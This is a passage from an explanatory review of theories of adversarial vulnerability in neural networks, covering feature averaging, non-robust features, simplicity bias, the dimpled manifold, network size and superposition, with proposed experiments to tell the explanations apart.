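| Feature | No attack | Length 10 | Length 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the positive projections minus sum of the negative ones | 1.00 | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| Projection onto one positive centre | 0.33 | −0.27 | −0.87 |
| Detector for one positive cluster (1 if the projection exceeds 27.7, otherwise 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
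| Sum of the positive detectors minus sum of the negative ones | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In his talk, Li describes the cluster centres as robust features and their average as a non-robust one. By the formal definition, the centres give robust features only when they are used as detectors with a threshold. Without a threshold, the projection onto a centre stops being useful at perturbation length 5.5, because the attacker can also change it on the 90% of examples that come from other clusters. Combining the detectors gives a robust feature that is as useful as the fragile average, so the fragility here comes from the learner.

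The best-known experiment of Ilyas and colleagues can't distinguish these two sources. They perturbed each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. The new training set looked mislabelled to a person, but a network trained on it classified ordinary test images well. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the class of ordinary images.

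The same experiment would probably work on the clustered data. Suppose we shift every input by 20 along the attack direction, towards a random label. An input's cluster then no longer predicts its new label, but the difference between the two sums still does. A new network that learned this difference would classify clean inputs correctly, even though the data allow a robust classifier.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions also admit non-robust features that combine useful robust features with useless non-robust ones. They argue that their experiments rule these out, since a network trained on such combinations wouldn't generalise. Their argument doesn't exclude class averages, because every projection in the sum helps to predict the label.

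Another experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" counts against averaging as the whole explanation. The researchers altered the training images so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network still predicted the label. Standard training on these images produced a fairly robust network. On the clustered data, the same filtering would keep the clusters, and a network trained on two labels would average them again. At least some of the fragility on images therefore seems to come from patterns in the data that filtering can remove.

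Much of the vulnerability remains after filtering, however. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, robust accuracy was 2.0% after standard training on the filtered images and 61.6% after adversarial training. Attacks on one network also affected others trained from different starting weights, so they conclude that the filtered images still contain non-robust features. Feature averaging would also produce attacks that transfer in this way, so the evidence fits both explanations.

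### Simplicity bias and the dimpled manifold

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and co-authors trained networks on data with several patterns, each sufficient to predict the label. They measured a pattern's simplicity by how many linear pieces a classifier needs to predict the label from it. The networks relied entirely on the simplest pattern, even when the researchers added more of the complex ones. Scrambling the simplest pattern reduced accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others had no effect.

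On the clustered data, both the averaged and the per-cluster network have to use all ten clusters, since each centre identifies only a tenth of the examples. Shuffling the projections onto any one centre among the examples would lower the averaged network's accuracy from 100% to about 93%. The averaged network uses every centre but combines them in the simplest way, so Li and colleagues call averaging a form of simplicity bias. That term needs care because earlier work had no general definition of a "feature", as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*.

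Simplicity and margin maximisation can also lead to different networks. Li mentions data on which gradient descent from small initial weights finds a linear classifier that maximises the margin only locally, while a more complicated network has a larger margin. On the orthogonal clusters, both lead to the averaged network, which is simpler and has smaller weights.

Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel proposed the dimpled manifold account in 2021. They assume that natural images lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. In their account, the decision boundary moves close to this surface early in training, then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. An attacker can therefore push an image across the boundary by moving it a short distance away from the surface, in a direction in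 which natural images hardly vary.

The averaged network's boundary is simple and close to every cluster, as in the dimpled manifold account, and Li presents the averaging theorem as a theoretical analysis of that account. The two match only partly. A nearly flat boundary already separates the clusters, so training doesn't need to add dimples, and the attack moves along the cluster centres, the directions in which the data vary most. The fragility that Melamed and colleagues later found outside the span of the training data is much closer to the dimpled manifold account.

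### Network size

Some theorists argue that robust networks must be very large. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that, for a broad range of data, a network that fits n noisy labels in d dimensions needs about nd parameters for its output to vary smoothly. That is about 3 million parameters for the 1,000 examples in the main simulation. The robust per-cluster network has only ten neurons, with 30,730 weights and biases. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the labels of the clustered data contain no noise, so the network has to learn only ten centres.

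Binghui Li and co-authors constructed a more extreme case in 2022. Exponentially many points lie just above and just below a flat boundary, which classifies them perfectly but is easy to attack. A robust boundary exists, but only an exponentially large family of functions can represent it. Li and colleagues note that the clustered data have a similar geometry. For the clustered data, however, a small network can represent the robust boundary, so the obstacle to robustness is training.

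Adding neurons doesn't help on the clustered data, since Min and Vidal's networks with 2,000 neurons still averaged ten clusters. If size were the obstacle, larger networks should do better.

### Superposition

A network can represent more patterns than a layer has neurons by giving the patterns overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Superposition usually works because only a few patterns occur in any one input, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly, and their overlaps add up.

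*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to represent 100 inputs with 20 hidden neurons. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. In a ResNet-18, they used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a layer's activity into separate patterns, to count the active patterns. PGD attacks raised the average count in the last group of layers from 126 to 351. They had no way to change superposition directly in such a network, so they couldn't measure how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

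In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues trained small linear networks to identify the class with the most evidence in the input. When the hidden layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, PGD attacks followed the direction calculated from the overlaps between features, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When it had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts fooled the network without also changing the correct answer. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

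Feature averaging can make a network fragile without superposition. The ten cluster centres are orthogonal and ten neurons are enough to represent them, but the trained network is still fragile. Superposition, as Stevinson and colleagues define it, also requires that the separate patterns can be recovered. They can't be recovered from the averaged network, because its hidden layer responds to all the positive clusters in almost the same way.

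The toy networks also had a separate label for every class, so training did not favor merging classes. Their robustness with a wide enough hidden layer is therefore consistent with the effect of cluster labels on the clustered data.

Neurons can mix patterns for other reasons too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes work by Victor Lecomte and co-authors on networks with enough neurons for every pattern. Random initial weights can still lead one neuron to represent several patterns, and regularisation or noise can preserve this arrangement. In feature averaging, every neuron of a class ends up with the same clusters, so the mixture doesn't depend on chance.

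Li and colleagues also see a parallel in attacks on CLIP by Yossi Gandelsman and co-authors (2024), who found neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts and used these combinations to write prompts for an image generator. One prompt described a cat in the sun with elephants in the background, and CLIP gave the resulting image a 65% probability of showing a dog and 35% of showing a cat. Such an attack exploits mixed neurons, but the parallel is loose because the attack adds whole objects to a picture instead of making a small change, and because CLIP's neurons mix unrelated concepts, while an averaged neuron mixes clusters with the same label.

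A measurement in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to averaging. It estimates how many separate patterns a layer represents, giving less weight to rarely used ones. Adversarial training raised this number to as much as twice its original value in tasks with two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% in tasks with ten. If superposition were the main problem, adversarial training should always lower the number.

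Averaging may explain the rise in the count. On the clustered data, an ideal count would be 2 for the averaged network and 10 for the per-cluster network, so adversarial training that separated the clusters would raise it. But Bereska and colleagues also found increases in wide networks trained on all ten classes, and they explain the overall pattern by a network's spare capacity for its task. One could test the two explanations by comparing networks trained to distinguish two single digits with networks trained to distinguish two merged groups of five digits. If averaging is responsible, the increase should be larger for the merged groups.

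### Is averaging a principal cause?

Li and colleagues argue that feature averaging is one of the main factors that make deep networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that averaging probably contributes when a single label covers distinct groups. For the broader claim to be true, the lower layers of a deep network would have to produce several separate patterns for each class. A later layer would have to add these patterns without first applying a threshold to each, and a small change to the pixels would have to shift many of them at once.

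The most obvious difficulty for feature averaging as an explanation is that networks trained on ten separate classes are still easy to fool, as Min and Vidal found with an ordinary ReLU network for handwritten digits. The labels already prevent the merging that Li and colleagues demonstrated, so averaging could explain this vulnerability only if it also occurred within each class, for example among different views or parts of the same object. Li and colleagues conjecture something like this, but nobody has shown it.

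Feature averaging also has trouble explaining how small successful attacks can be. Stevinson and colleagues fooled image networks by changing each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range, which is about 3% of the typical variation of a pixel in CIFAR-10. In the two-layer model, an attack this small relative to the input would require about 500 clusters. Deeper layers may amplify small changes, but then the amplification would explain much of the networks' fragility.

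Some of the smallest attacks also fail on other networks trained from different random weights, whereas an attack on averaged neurons should work on them. Crawford and colleagues compared each attacked network with four others trained in the same way. At small radii, a sizeable share of the successful attacks hardly affected the other networks, but at larger radii most attacks affected them too. When the researchers deliberately made attacks that didn't transfer, slight rotations, crops and colour changes restored the correct answer in 86% of cases. Such attacks seem to exploit quirks of a single network, which averaging doesn't explain.

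Whether merging a class is harmful depends on where it happens. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) trained each hidden layer separately, with a penalty that controls the ratio of distances between classes to distances within them. On handwritten digits and greyscale CIFAR-10 images, their network withstood one-step attacks better than a conventionally trained network, and its deeper layers were more robust.

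This need not contradict the feature-averaging explanation, even though the method draws the examples of a class together. The per-cluster network also merges its clusters, but this does no harm because each neuron has already applied its threshold. Ren and colleagues trained with ten labels and aimed for a ratio only slightly above one, which leaves each class spread out. Their results therefore don't establish what happens when a class contains several distinct groups.

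To test whether feature averaging makes a deep network fragile, researchers could train one from scratch on two merged classes and follow an attack through its layers. If a layer averages ten groups, the attack should move that layer's activity by similar amounts along all ten group centres. If the layer keeps the groups apart, most of the movement should be along two centres, that of the input's own group and that of one group from the other class. Researchers could then put separate thresholded detectors in place of the layer that adds up the groups, and attack the pixels again. If the new attacks had to be much larger, averaging would be an important cause of that network's fragility. If they were just as small, the main cause would be elsewhere, probably in the layers below.
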